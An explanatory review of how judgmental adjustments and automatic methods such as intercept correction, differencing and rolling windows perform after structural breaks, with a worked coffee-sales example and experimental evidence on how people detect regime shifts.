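# When human judgment improves or degrades model forecasts after structural breaks

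## Forecasting models, structural breaks and the ways people step in

A forecasting model is a rule for turning past data into an estimate of a future value. Shops use such models to order stock, and central banks use them when setting interest rates. A planner or an economist usually reviews the model's figure and may change it before anyone acts on it. Forecasting researchers call the untouched figure the baseline forecast, the change a judgmental adjustment, and the figure people act on the final forecast. Adjustment matters most just after a change that the past data do not reflect, because the model can then go badly wrong, and a person may or may not do better. Research on combining judgment with statistical models grew quickly from the mid-1980s. *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) gathered 47 empirical studies,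 nearly all less than fifteen years old. It found that combining the two generally improved accuracy when the experts knew the field, and harmed it when their judgment was biased or unstructured.

### What a model takes for granted

Suppose a supermarket must order next week's ground coffee today. A very simple model forecasts sales as the average of the last four weeks. If the shop sold 98, 103, 101 and 98 packets, the forecast is 100. The forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecast is made, is one week. The naive or no-change forecast is even simpler and repeats last week's sales. Exponential smoothing is an average that gives recent weeks more weight than old ones. A regression includes causes such as price, and a neural network can learn patterns from thousands of products at once.

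All of these extrapolate past patterns, which need not be a constant level. *What can be forecast?*, a section of a standard forecasting textbook, explains that forecasters usually assume the environment will keep changing as it has so far, rather than stand still. A seasonal model can forecast a jump in coffee sales every December, for example, because the historical data include many Decembers.

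Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, define a stationary series as one whose mean and variance stay the same over time, so that the date of an observation does not matter. Under stationarity, one can prove, for instance, that a model that includes the true causes will outperform one that leaves them out. Such guarantees no longer apply once the mean can jump and the model is not exactly right. A model that described the past correctly can then forecast worse than a cruder one that just follows the latest figures. Any comparison between human judgment and a model therefore depends heavily on which model is used.

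### Breaks, outliers and drift

Suppose the shop has sold about 100 packets a week for a year. A discount store opens across the road, and sales fall to 60 and stay there. This is a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in the process that generates the data, sometimes called a regime change. It is also a location shift, a break in which the long-run average of a series moves to a new level. Other breaks leave the average unchanged. Weekly sales might start to swing between 40 and 160, or a price cut might begin to bring in twice as many extra customers as before. Castle and Hendry single out location shifts as the main cause of forecast failure, by which they mean forecasts that are much less accurate than expected.

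Forecasts can also get worse even though the relationship that the model captures has not changed. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes the case in which the link between predictor and outcome holds steady but the outcome becomes more variable, so the predictor explains a smaller share of the variation. Someone who rebuilt the model in response would be trying to correct a relationship that was still right.

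An outlier is a one-off. Snow closes the roads, the shop sells 60 packets, and the next week it sells 100 again. Drift is slow, as when the neighbourhood empties and sales fall by one packet a week, from 100 to 60 over 40 weeks. A model that relies on recent data handles drift fairly well. The four-week average would be about two and a half packets too high throughout the decline, whereas the discount store causes a gap of 40 packets in a single week.

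After one bad week, the snow and the discount store have produced the same sales figure, so the sales record can't show which was responsible. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for forecasting medicine sales, lists other causes that can look alike in the data: lower demand, missing stock, late deliveries, a change in distribution, or a revision to how sales are reported. The cause affects how much to order next. If the shelf was empty for half the week, customers still wanted 100 packets, and a planner who cuts the next order to 60 prolongs the shortage.

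Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when new data differ systematically from the data used to train a model. The term is broader than structural break. The discount store causes a distribution shift, but so does using a model trained on city supermarkets in a village shop, where nothing has changed over time. In both cases, the model does not match the data it is applied to. In *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, Castle and Hendry describe this mismatch for economic data, when the distribution of a variable has changed relative to its past but the forecasting model has not.

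### Before the break, just after it, and later

Before a break, the forecaster's task is to predict it. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out six requirements. The break must be predictable in principle, relevant information must exist, and that information must be available in time. The model must use the information, the forecaster needs a workable way to select the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami fell short on the early requirements because nobody had the information to predict the earthquake that caused it, and the Indian Ocean lacked the warning devices that already tracked such waves in the Pacific. The three economists could offer no clear-cut example of an economic break that had been forecast.

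They do, however, separate two kinds of information, which helps explain what a person might contribute. One kind covers the regular forces, such as prices and incomes, that economists put into their models. The other covers the causes of sudden shifts, which may come from law, politics or technology. Their example is Britain's Banking Act of 1984, which allowed banks to pay interest on deposits that customers could withdraw at any time and so abruptly changed how much money people wanted to hold. Most models of money demand have no variable for a statute, but anyone who read the newspapers could have known about this one. The coffee planner is in the same position if a notice on the building opposite has announced the new store for months. But the planner can't tell from the notice that sales will fall by 40 packets rather than 10, and so still has to guess the size of the break.

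Just after a structural break, forecasters need to diagnose what has changed, and software can do part of this. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, treat a run of growing one-step-ahead errors with the same sign as the signal that a trend has shifted. But a run takes time to build up, and people may act on the bad forecasts in the meantime. A planner can investigate directly without waiting for a run of errors, but may also mistake the effect of a snowfall for that of a new competitor.

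Later, the task is to keep track of how much of the change the model has absorbed. In the coffee example the four-week average takes in one low week after another, and its forecasts go from 100 to 90, 80, 70 and finally 60. The correct adjustment therefore shrinks from minus 40 to nothing within five weeks. Other methods have other timetables. *SynForecast* (2026) demonstrated this with 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each, and a second copy of every series that was identical up to a chosen month and then jumped to a new level. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

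- The seasonal naive method, which copies the value from the same month a year earlier, suffered only if the jump fell within its last year of data.
- An automatic exponential-smoothing method paid a small price for any jump six or more months back, and coped with a jump exactly six months back far better than its rivals.
- A neural network that received only the latest 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps and strongly affected by jumps inside that window.

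The simulated data contained clean, single jumps, and the results were as expected. They still imply that a planner who does not know how far back a method looks cannot know when to withdraw an adjustment. It is also uncertain how long the break will last, since the discount store may close again, and old sales figures are little help in predicting that.

### The forms that intervention takes

Adjusting a model's output is the familiar way to step in. Armstrong and Collopy cite a survey of forecasters at 96 American corporations in which about 45 per cent claimed that they always adjusted their statistical forecasts and 9 per cent that they never did. Sometimes a committee makes the adjustments. The OTexts textbook section *Judgmental adjustments* describes how Tourism Australia's statistical forecasts went first to a group of researchers and economists and then to a panel from industry and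 government, each of which changed the figures by consensus. The published forecasts turned out too optimistic, and the textbook suggests the panels may have confused forecasts with targets.

A person can instead change the model. The coffee planner might discard all data from before the store opened, switch to a method that reacts faster, or add a variable that equals zero before the opening and one from then on. Intercept correction, which adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast to put it back on track, is another such change. In each case, the person makes the judgment once and the model then runs without further help. Every model involves this sort of judgment, whether or not there has been a break. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note that people choose the data, the variables and the procedures, and that this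 may matter particularly for complex machine-learning methods.

Forecast combination is a weighted average of two or more forecasts of the same quantity. If the model gives *M* and the planner independently writes down *P*, the combined forecast is

*F* = *M* + *w*(*P* − *M*),

where *w* is the weight on the planner. With *M* = 100, *P* = 60 and equal weights, *F* is 80. Written this way, averaging looks just like an adjustment of minus 20, and arithmetically it is one. The difference lies in the procedure: the planner commits to a figure before seeing the model's, and somebody fixes the weight in advance. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights as the benchmark, especially for uncertain or unstable series.

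An override is a person's decision to set aside a model's output in a particular case. For example, a doctor might disregard a risk score for one patient, or the coffee buyer might ignore the forecast for the week of a street festival. The model's output stands in all other cases, so the value of overriding depends on which cases the person picks.

Forecast revisions no longer have to come from a person. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses an agent built on a large language model to revise a baseline forecast. The agent can take only a limited set of actions and must give evidence for each one. Researchers can score its revisions the same way they score a human planner's.

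### Keeping score

A forecast's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. Mean squared error is the average of their squares, so one error of 20 counts as much as four errors of 10. Both must be calculated on data that were not used to fit the model. How closely a model fits its own past data is a different measure, and it is almost irrelevant after a break.

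The best response to a suspected break can depend on how forecast error is measured. Suppose the shop has just sold 60 packets instead of 100, and the planner believes the fall will last with probability *p* and otherwise vanish next week. To minimise the expected squared error, the planner should forecast 100 − 40*p*. To minimise the expected absolute error, the forecast should be 100 if *p* is below one half and 60 if it is above. With *p* = 0.4, the two rules give 84 and 100, so whether hedging looks sensible or timid depends on the measure. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) advises against using mean squared error and recommends that forecasters choose their criteria beforehand, which is also good advice for anyone comparing people with models.

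Forecast value added is the change in accuracy that results from adjusting a baseline forecast. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, an article for business forecasters, applies the idea to every step in a company's forecasting process, starting from the no-change forecast, which he likens to a placebo. In his illustration, the average error falls from 50 per cent for the no-change forecast to 40 per cent for the statistical model, then rises to 42 per cent after management changes the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, studied data on about 147,000 forecasts and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

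The coffee example shows why a single comparison is not enough. Suppose the planner foresees the discount store's effect perfectly, subtracts 40 packets from the four-week average, and then forgets to remove the adjustment.

| Week after opening | Actual sales | Four-week average (baseline) | Baseline minus 40 (final) | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
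| 3 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 | 20 | 8 |

Forecast value added totals zero over the five weeks. It was plus 40 in the first week and minus 40 in the fifth, and it will stay at minus 40 until someone notices. The simplest method available, which uses no foresight, has been more accurate than both the model and the adjusted forecast.

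The no-change forecast does so well partly because the numbers are tidy. Real sales vary randomly, and a method that copies last week's sales copies that variation too, so a model that adapts quickly is less accurate when nothing has changed. If the random part of weekly sales has variance σ² and each week is independent of the others, then in a stable period the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 2σ², against 1.25σ² for the four-week average. Gilliland gives the example of a company that sells 1,000 units in the last week of the year and gears up for 1,000 a week, then sells 100 and gears down again.

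This scoring requires a record of the baseline forecast, the final forecast and the outcome for every item and period. Weekly forecasts for 100 products produce only 5,200 records a year, but a planner who types the new number over the old one destroys the comparison. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would also store the data as they stood when the forecast went out, so that later corrections do not affect the test and nobody credits the model with a planner's change. Outcomes can also mislead, because sales from an empty shelf do not measure demand and a warning that people heed can prevent the event it forecast. Castle and colleagues compare such a warning to a brake repair that soon afterwards allows a driver to make a successful emergency stop, after which the driver does not complain to the garage that there was no accident.

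### The question, stated precisely

After a structural break, there are three forecasts to compare. The first comes from the old model, left unchanged. The second comes from a model that adapts automatically, using a rule fixed before the break. The third is the final forecast, after a person has stepped in. Under what conditions does the final forecast have a smaller average error than both of the others?

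The old model is easier to beat than the adaptive one. In the first week after the discount store opens, any forecast between 21 and 99 packets is better than the old model's forecast of 100, so a planner can improve on it with only a vague sense that sales will fall. To beat the adaptive model, the planner must adjust sooner, estimate the size of the fall more accurately, or better judge which falls will last.

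The comparison also has to include the weeks in which nothing broke. Suppose a planner cuts the forecast from 100 packets to 60 after every bad week. If the fall lasts, the next week's error is 40 packets smaller than if the forecast had stayed at 100. If the fall was only due to snow, the error is 40 packets larger. The habit therefore reduces error on average only if more than half of such falls last. A study that looks only at what people did after known breaks will count the reductions in error and leave out the increases.

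## What a break does to a model and how far the model can correct itself

The coffee planner's four-week average was too high for four weeks after the discount store opened, and then it was right again. Many models never recover. In the 1990s, Hendry and the economist Michael Clements began studying which faults make a model's forecasts fail, and Castle joined them later. They find that a model can be wrong in many respects and still forecast about as well as its record suggests. But a shift in the long-run average makes forecasts fail, because it produces errors in the same direction every time.

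### Why an imperfect model usually survives

Take a version of the coffee shop in which weekly sales have a long-run mean *m* of 100 packets and some momentum. If sales are 20 above the mean this week, they will on average be 10 above it next week. The fraction that carries over is the persistence *r*, here 0.5, and the rule is

next week's sales = *m* + *r*(this week's sales − *m*) + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, so a planner who knows the rule has a mean squared error of 100, the variance of the noise. Nobody can do better without extra information.

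Now suppose that the planner has never noticed the momentum and forecasts 100 every week. The mean squared error is 133, a third higher than if the planner had used it. But the errors still average zero, and the mean squared error was also 133 in the past, so the forecasts are as accurate as the planner would expect from the record. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, prove the general result that, as long as the process is stationary, a regression that leaves out relevant variables has larger errors than the full one but no bias, because its constant term absorbs the average effect of the missing variables.

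Changes in the other parameters also do limited damage. If persistence jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 while the mean stays at 100, a planner who keeps using 0.5 has a mean squared error of 125, but the errors still average zero. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, divide forecast error into seven sources, including imprecise estimates and faulty data, and check whether each averages to zero. Sources that do only spread the errors more widely. They call a location shift during the forecast period the main cause of systematic forecast failure because its effect does not average to zero.

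The distinction between a wrong model and a changed world is not sharp. A model of coffee sales with no variable for competitors may lose no accuracy from the omission for years, then lose a great deal in the week a competitor arrives. Clements and Hendry note that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as the data. A model that already contains the right step variable does not break, but someone has to know to include that variable.

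### The arithmetic of a shift

Suppose that a rival shop closes and the long-run mean moves from 100 to 130, a shift *d* of 30. If this week's sales are *y*, the expected level *h* weeks from now is

(*m* + *d*) + *r*<sup>*h*</sup>(*y* − *m* − *d*),

while the old model's forecast is

*m* + *r*<sup>*h*</sup>(*y* − *m*).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (1 − *r*<sup>*h*</sup>)*d*. The forecast is too low by 15 packets one week ahead, 22.5 two weeks ahead and 26.25 three weeks ahead, and the gap approaches 30 at long horizons. The bias doesn't depend on *y* or the date, so at each horizon it is the same next month as it is today.

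Momentum also delays the full effect. Sales rise gradually towards 130, on average to 115, then 122.5, then 126.25. The old model's one-week forecasts for those weeks are 100, 107.5 and 111.25, each 15 short. The forecasts are rising, which may reassure a planner who looks only at their direction. Once sales settle around 130, the model forecasts about 115 every week, because its formula pulls every forecast back towards 100.

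The same pull shows up in real forecasts. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plot a series of forecasts of American output, each extending eight quarters ahead, against the actual figures. When the Great Recession began, forecast after forecast pointed back up towards the old growth path, and the errors did not shrink until near the bottom of the slump. They call such plots hedgehog graphs because the failed forecasts stick out like spines.

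In the coffee example, the bias adds 15² = 225 to the noise variance of 100, so the one-week mean squared error is 325. Updating the model with all the data reduces the bias only slowly. After 100 weeks around the old mean and 10 around the new one, the overall average is only 102.7.

### Putting the forecast back on track

The quickest repair is intercept correction, which here means adding last week's error to this week's forecast. After the shift, last week's error was 15 plus last week's noise. Adding it cancels the bias and leaves an error of this week's noise minus last week's. The mean squared error is then 200, double the noise variance but still much lower than the 325 without the correction.

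If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the old model has a mean squared error of 225 + 400 = 625, and the corrected one has 800. The correction now increases the error, although the shift is the same size. Correcting removes a squared bias of ((1 − *r*)*d*)² but adds the noise variance a second time, so it reduces the error only when the bias (1 − *r*)*d*, ignoring its sign, is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. The same rule holds at longer horizons if the planner carries the corrected constant forward, because the bias and the added noise grow by the same factor. High persistence makes correction less useful because it reduces the bias. With *r* = 0.9, the shift of 30 produces a one-week bias of only 3.

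A partial correction does better than a full correction or none. If the bias is *B* and the noise variance is σ², the best fraction of last week's error to add is *B*²/(*B*² + σ²). For a bias of 15, this is 69 per cent when the noise has a standard deviation of 10, giving a mean squared error of 169, and 36 per cent when the standard deviation is 20, giving 544. But the formula requires *B*, which nobody knows after one bad week.

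A second remedy is differencing, which means modeling the change in the series instead of its level. For the coffee series, the differenced model forecasts next week's sales as this week's sales plus half of the latest change. The old mean is no longer in the formula, so it cannot affect the forecast. Castle and colleagues show that differencing a fitted model in this way is the same as adding its latest error to the next forecast. A simpler version drops the fitted model and forecasts that next week's sales will equal this week's.

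The table gives the expected squared error of several methods in the example with noise of 10. Week 1 is the first week under the new mean, and the planner makes each forecast one week ahead.

| Week after the shift | Old model | Old model plus last error | Old model plus average of last four errors | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 425 | 350 | 358 |
| 2 | 325 | 200 | 252 | 190 |
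| 3 | 325 | 200 | 181 | 147 |
| 4 | 325 | 200 | 139 | 137 |
| 5 | 325 | 200 | 125 | 134 |
| If no shift occurs | 100 | 200 | 125 | 133 |

In week 1, every remedy is worse than doing nothing because the errors it uses date from before the shift and are only noise. The single-error correction takes full effect from week 2, while the four-error average takes longer to do so but ends up less noisy. The no-change forecast does well here because sales have momentum.

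Castle and colleagues describe these devices as insurance, because the forecaster accepts noisier forecasts in return for protection against a long run of errors. In their test on British data from early 2008 to mid-2011, a model that forecast annual economic growth from past growth had a root mean squared error of 1.65 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.13 points too high on average. Intercept correction reduced the root mean squared error to 0.98 and the average overestimate to 0.10. The test used a single release of the data from July 2011, whereas a forecaster in 2008 had only preliminary figures. Any mistake in the latest figure carries over directly into an intercept correction.

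Correction made one model's forecasts of British unemployment for 2009–2014 worse, raising the root mean squared error from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points. Output had fallen by 6 per cent, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 per cent, and its relationship with interest rates and growth held up, so there was no location shift to correct. Six annual forecasts are a small sample, but in the same exercise on 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when unemployment did shift, the adaptive devices forecast better. A planner who corrects everything in a crisis will therefore make some forecasts worse, depending on which means the crisis has shifted.

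### Shorter memories

A forecaster can also shorten the model's memory. A rolling window estimates the model on, say, the latest 20 observations and discards the rest. Exponential weights keep all the data but favour recent observations, as exponential smoothing does. A shorter memory responds faster but gives noisier estimates.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, measured the trade-off on simulated series with a single break at observation 110. They scored forecasts from observation 100 to 150, with 500 runs per setting. They also tried a method that runs a statistical test for a break every period. When the test signals a break, the forecaster waits five periods and then moves gradually to a model fitted only on later data. The figures below are root mean squared errors relative to a model that uses all the data, so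 values below 1 are improvements. The columns show how far the constant term moved.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 observations | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Latest 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average of forecasts from every window length | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Fast-fading weights | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
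| Slow-fading weights | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Test for a break, then switch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The break test is the safest method but gains the least, because small breaks are hard to detect, detection comes late, and the new model then needs data. The 20-observation window gains the most after the largest shift but raises forecast error by 9 per cent when there is no break. Averaging over every window length raises error by only 1 per cent without a break and reduces it by 21 per cent after the largest shift, so it seems to offer good protection for a small loss of accuracy.

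No method was best in every setting. When the mean of a series shifted repeatedly, weights that fade quickly on older data were usually the most accurate. They never did well when the breaks came in the persistence or the constant of a series with momentum. Eklund and colleagues found broadly similar results for many British and American economic series. How quickly a model should discount old data therefore depends on how often breaks come and what kind they are, and a long calm record provides little evidence about either. An electricity forecasting contest held after the pandemic began, described later, tested adaptive methods in a real emergency.

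Averaging different kinds of model is another way to hedge. In Castle and Hendry's simulations, an average of an economic model, an adaptive device and a simple autoregression often came close to the lowest squared error for one-step forecasts. But in the British growth and unemployment exercises, the average of all the methods never ranked first or second.

### Two tests from late 2026

*SynForecast* also tested forecasts made before the jump, using the artificial monthly series described in the previous section. Each jump was three times the typical standard deviation of the series. The figures below are the average absolute error over 18 months, divided by the average error from copying the same month of the previous year in the earlier data.

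| Position of the jump | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months after | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

The choice of method matters a lot once a break is several months old, but very little when it is new. Exponential smoothing's lead was much smaller when the break was one month old than when it was six months old, and at one month all three methods forecast poorly. When the jump came after the forecast, all three had about the same error, and the neural network, the most accurate method in calm conditions, lost the most accuracy. The error in the last row is lower than in the row above because a jump six months into the period affects only part of the forecast.

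The other test used a real series with one very large break, the American unemployment rate from January 1948 to September 2025. In *4Cast Lab*, a description of free forecasting software, Gogas (2026) trained ten models on data up to early 2010 and tested them on forecasts made from April 2010 onwards. The test period includes April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4 to 14.8 per cent.

One month ahead, the no-change forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.824 percentage points. None of the ten models, and none from two established forecasting libraries, improved on it by more than 1 per cent, and one popular automatic method was 17 per cent worse. At every horizon from one month to twelve, a procedure that discards models with distinguishably larger errors than the best model kept all ten.

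The size of the jump explains this. The no-change forecast missed April 2020 by 10.4 points, and that single miss accounts for about 86 per cent of its mean squared error over the 185 one-month forecasts. The other 184 months, in which the models might have differed usefully, contribute little.

Twelve months ahead, a model built from many small decision trees had an error 19 per cent below that of the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value. Gogas does not treat this as a discovery. His selection procedure, which used only the earlier data, had chosen linear models, and these were 9 to 35 per cent worse than no change. A test that allows for having tried ten models could not rule out luck. He also simulated series for which the no-change forecast is the best possible, and in 32 per cent of them the best of the ten models still appeared to beat it.

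Two models that a test cannot tell apart may still differ in accuracy. In simulations with a strong real pattern and 60 test months, Gogas's main test detected the better model's advantage only 36 per cent of the time. One huge break makes such comparisons less reliable, and would do the same to a comparison between people and models. An economist who happened to expect a jump in April 2020 would have an outstanding average score for 2010 to 2025, however good or bad the other 184 forecasts were. Judging whether a person handles breaks well therefore takes many breaks or many series.

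### What is left for people

None of these devices anticipates a break. Castle and Hendry state that no known method protects against a shift that comes after the forecast. Clements and Hendry say their own differencing device "does not really 'forecast'" and instead tracks outcomes closely after the event. In week 1 of the coffee table, the break comes after the forecast. A planner who had heard that the rival was closing, and who knew what share of its customers would come over, could have cut that week's squared error from 325 to 100, far below what any automatic method in the table achieves.

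The devices also use no information about the cause of a fall in sales, and one bad week does not reveal it, as the snow and the discount store showed. Castle and colleagues add that a break and a measurement error look identical in a single observation but call for opposite responses. Suppose the shop is still at its old mean of 100 and snow cuts one week's sales to 60. For the following week, the old model forecasts 80, the no-change forecast is 60, and the old model plus its last error gives 40. Sales return to about 100. The device that reacts most strongly to a real shift therefore has the largest error, while a planner who knew about the snow would have left the forecast at 100.

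How long the change lasts also matters. If the rival shop reopens and the mean drops back from 130 to 100, the old model is right again, while the corrected forecast is 15 packets too high for another week. People may know about a lease, a court date or the expected end of a strike, but they still have to turn that into a number of packets.

The adaptive methods are the benchmark for that number. Suppose the planner adds a fixed amount to the old model's forecast after the mean has moved to 130. In week 1 the best available automatic forecast is the old model itself, and any addition between 0 and 30 packets beats it. By week 5 the best automatic forecast is the four-error average, with a squared error of 125, and the addition has to be between 10 and 20 packets to beat it. A planner who compares the result only with the old model will still see an improvement from adding 5 packets, even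 though a simple automatic correction would do better.

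## How well people notice that something has changed

Before adding or subtracting packets, a planner has to notice that sales have changed and have not just had a bad week. Psychologists test this with urns of coloured balls, where the experimenter knows when the change came and how sure a perfect reasoner would be after each draw. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) found that people tend to see changes that have not happened when the evidence is noisy and changes are rare, and to be slow to accept real ones when the evidence is clear and changes are common.

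### The urn experiments

A computer draws ten balls, one at a time, starting from a red urn in which, say, 60 per cent of the balls are red and 40 per cent are blue. Before each draw, there is a fixed chance that the computer switches permanently to a blue urn with those proportions reversed. After each draw, the participant states the probability that the switch has happened. The screen always shows the chance of a switch and the mix of balls in each urn, so the participant has all the information needed to work out the right answer.

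Bayes' rule gives that answer, most easily in odds, meaning the probability that the switch has happened divided by the probability that it has not. Let *q* be the chance of a switch before each draw. Let *d* be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one, which is 1.5 for 60/40 urns and 9 for 90/10 urns. After a blue ball,

new odds = *d* × (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*),

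and after a red ball the formula divides by *d* instead of multiplying.

In a calm, noisy setting, with a 1 per cent chance of a switch and 60/40 urns, the odds that a switch has happened start at zero. The first blue ball raises them to 1.5 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.015, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. A blue ball is weak evidence of a switch because 40 per cent of the balls in the red urn are blue. Eight blue balls in a row raise the probability to only 44 per cent, and it takes a ninth to make a switch more likely than not. In a changeable, clear setting, with a 10 per cent chance of a switch and 90/10 urns, the first blue ball raises the odds to 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1, a probability of 50 per cent. A second raises the probability to 92 per cent.

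People's answers in the two settings are much closer together than they should be. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People react mainly to the latest signal, here the colour of the balls, and too little to how noisy and changeable its source is. The hypothesis predicts relative error, with more overreaction in stable settings with noisy signals than in changeable settings with clear ones. It could still be true if people underreacted everywhere, as long as they underreacted less in the stable, noisy settings.

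In Massey and Wu's first study, 40 participants each completed 18 trials, in settings with a switch chance between 2 and 20 per cent and urns from 60/40 to 90/10. In 11 of the 12 settings, they raised their estimates too little after a blue ball. With a 2 per cent switch chance and 60/40 urns, the median rise was 2.2 percentage points, when Bayes' rule called for 5.6. With a 20 per cent switch chance and 90/10 urns, it was 11.6 points, when Bayes' rule called for 23.1. The shortfall in points was much larger in the second setting, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was a little smaller as a share of the correct rise. The raw figures therefore support the hypothesis less strongly than the statistical model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers.

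Their second study is more convincing. They chose sequences of six balls so that the correct final probability of a change was nearly the same in every setting. With a 5 per cent switch chance and 60/40 urns, three red balls followed by three blue ones give a probability of 41 per cent. The order red, red, blue, red, blue, red gives the same probability with a 15 per cent chance and 80/20 urns, but it looks much less like a change. The 32 participants generally gave estimates that were too high when the sequence suggested a change but the setting did not, and too low in the opposite case. Individually, 29 of them showed this pattern.

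A third study asked 50 students only to predict the colour of the next ball. The best strategy is to start predicting blue once the blue urn is more likely than the red one. In the setting with the rarest switches and the noisiest signals, students first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was only 11 per cent on average. In the setting with the most frequent switches and the clearest signals, they waited until it was 90 per cent. Some early predictions may be guesses, since a student who occasionally bets on blue for variety will produce a low figure without believing that anything has changed. Across all settings, students changed their prediction 42 per cent more often than the best strategy would, and were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best strategy.

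### Forecasting a moving level

In *Demand forecasting behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) asked students to forecast the next value of an artificial demand series, a task closer to planners' work than the one with urns. Two kinds of random shock affect the series. Temporary shocks, with standard deviation *n*, affect one period only, like the snow. Lasting shocks, with standard deviation *c*, change the underlying level. A small lasting shock occurs in every period, so the series has many small location shifts rather than one large break.

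For such a series, the best simple rule is exponential smoothing:

next forecast = last forecast + *a* × (last outcome − last forecast).

The weight *a* says how much of the last error to believe. If *W* is the variance of the lasting shocks divided by that of the temporary ones, *c*²/*n*², the best weight is

*a* = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*)).

If the two kinds of shock are equally large, *W* is 1 and the best weight is 0.62. With no lasting shocks, *W* and the best weight are both zero, and a forecaster who has learned the level should ignore every error. With *c* = 40 and *n* = 10, *W* is 16 and the best weight is 0.94, so the forecast should be close to the latest outcome.

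The students used 0.39 where they should have used 0, and 0.70 where they should have used 0.94. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues repeated both conditions online with 135 students in Dallas and 139 in Michigan (*Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*). This was part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023), which selected ten prominent experiments to repeat.

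| Weight on the last error | Stable level (*c* = 0) | Unstable level (*c* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| Original students | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Dallas | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Michigan | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The new students came slightly closer to the best weights but erred in the same directions. They did respond to the setting, using more than twice as much weight in the unstable condition as in the stable one. The fitted equations show that in the stable condition all three groups tended to pull their forecasts back towards about 500 units. They had therefore partly recognised that the level was fixed, but they still reacted to the noise around it.

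Kremer and colleagues found that the loss from these errors was larger in stable environments than in unstable ones. The smoothing rule shows why. A forecaster who always uses weight *a* has an expected squared error of

*n*² + (*a*²*n*² + *c*²) / (*a*(2 − *a*)).

In the stable condition, a weight of 0.39 gives a mean squared error of about 124, which is 24 per cent larger than the 100 achieved by a forecaster who knows the level and always predicts it. In the unstable condition, a weight of 0.70 gives about 1,912, which is 7 per cent larger than the best possible 1,794. Underreaction adds proportionally less error there because most of the error comes from the next lasting shock, which is unpredictable. The coffee planner therefore faces the greater danger during the long stretches when nothing has changed. After one snowy week, a weight of 0.39 would cut the next forecast by 16 packets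 for no reason.

Professional forecasters revise by a similar rule. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) fitted the same equation to the American Survey of Professional Forecasters and found a weight reliably different from zero for each of the 21 economic variables covered.

The result shows that the rule describes them, but not whether they choose the right weight for each variable. Language models show a weaker form of the same tendency. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran Kremer and colleagues' two conditions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all now old. Their weights were 0.08 to 0.16 in the stable condition and 0.20 to 0.33 in the unstable one, so they reacted less to noise than the students did and adjusted far more slowly to a moving level.

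### Why people react too similarly

The most detailed measurement of system neglect comes from *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, published in *eLife*. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) gave 30 people the urn task in a brain scanner and estimated which switch chances and which urns would best explain each person's answers. On average, participants treated a 1 per cent chance of a switch as 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 6.5 per cent. A blue ball should multiply the odds of a switch by 1.5 with 60/40 urns and by 9 with 90/10 urns, but participants behaved as if it multiplied them by 1.98 and 3.50. With these averages in the formula above, one blue ball gives a probability of about 7 per cent in the calm, noisy setting, where the correct answer is 1.5 per cent, and 20 per cent in the changeable, clear one, where it is 50 per cent.

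In a review published by *eLife*, one reviewer doubted that these numbers show neglect. The switch chances in the experiment averaged about 5 per cent. If participants pulled every figure they saw towards that average, they would overestimate 1 per cent and underestimate 10 per cent, and the data would look the same. The reviewer also suggested that some participants may have ignored the figures or moved their answers towards 50 per cent, and that people generally reason badly with probabilities given as numbers.

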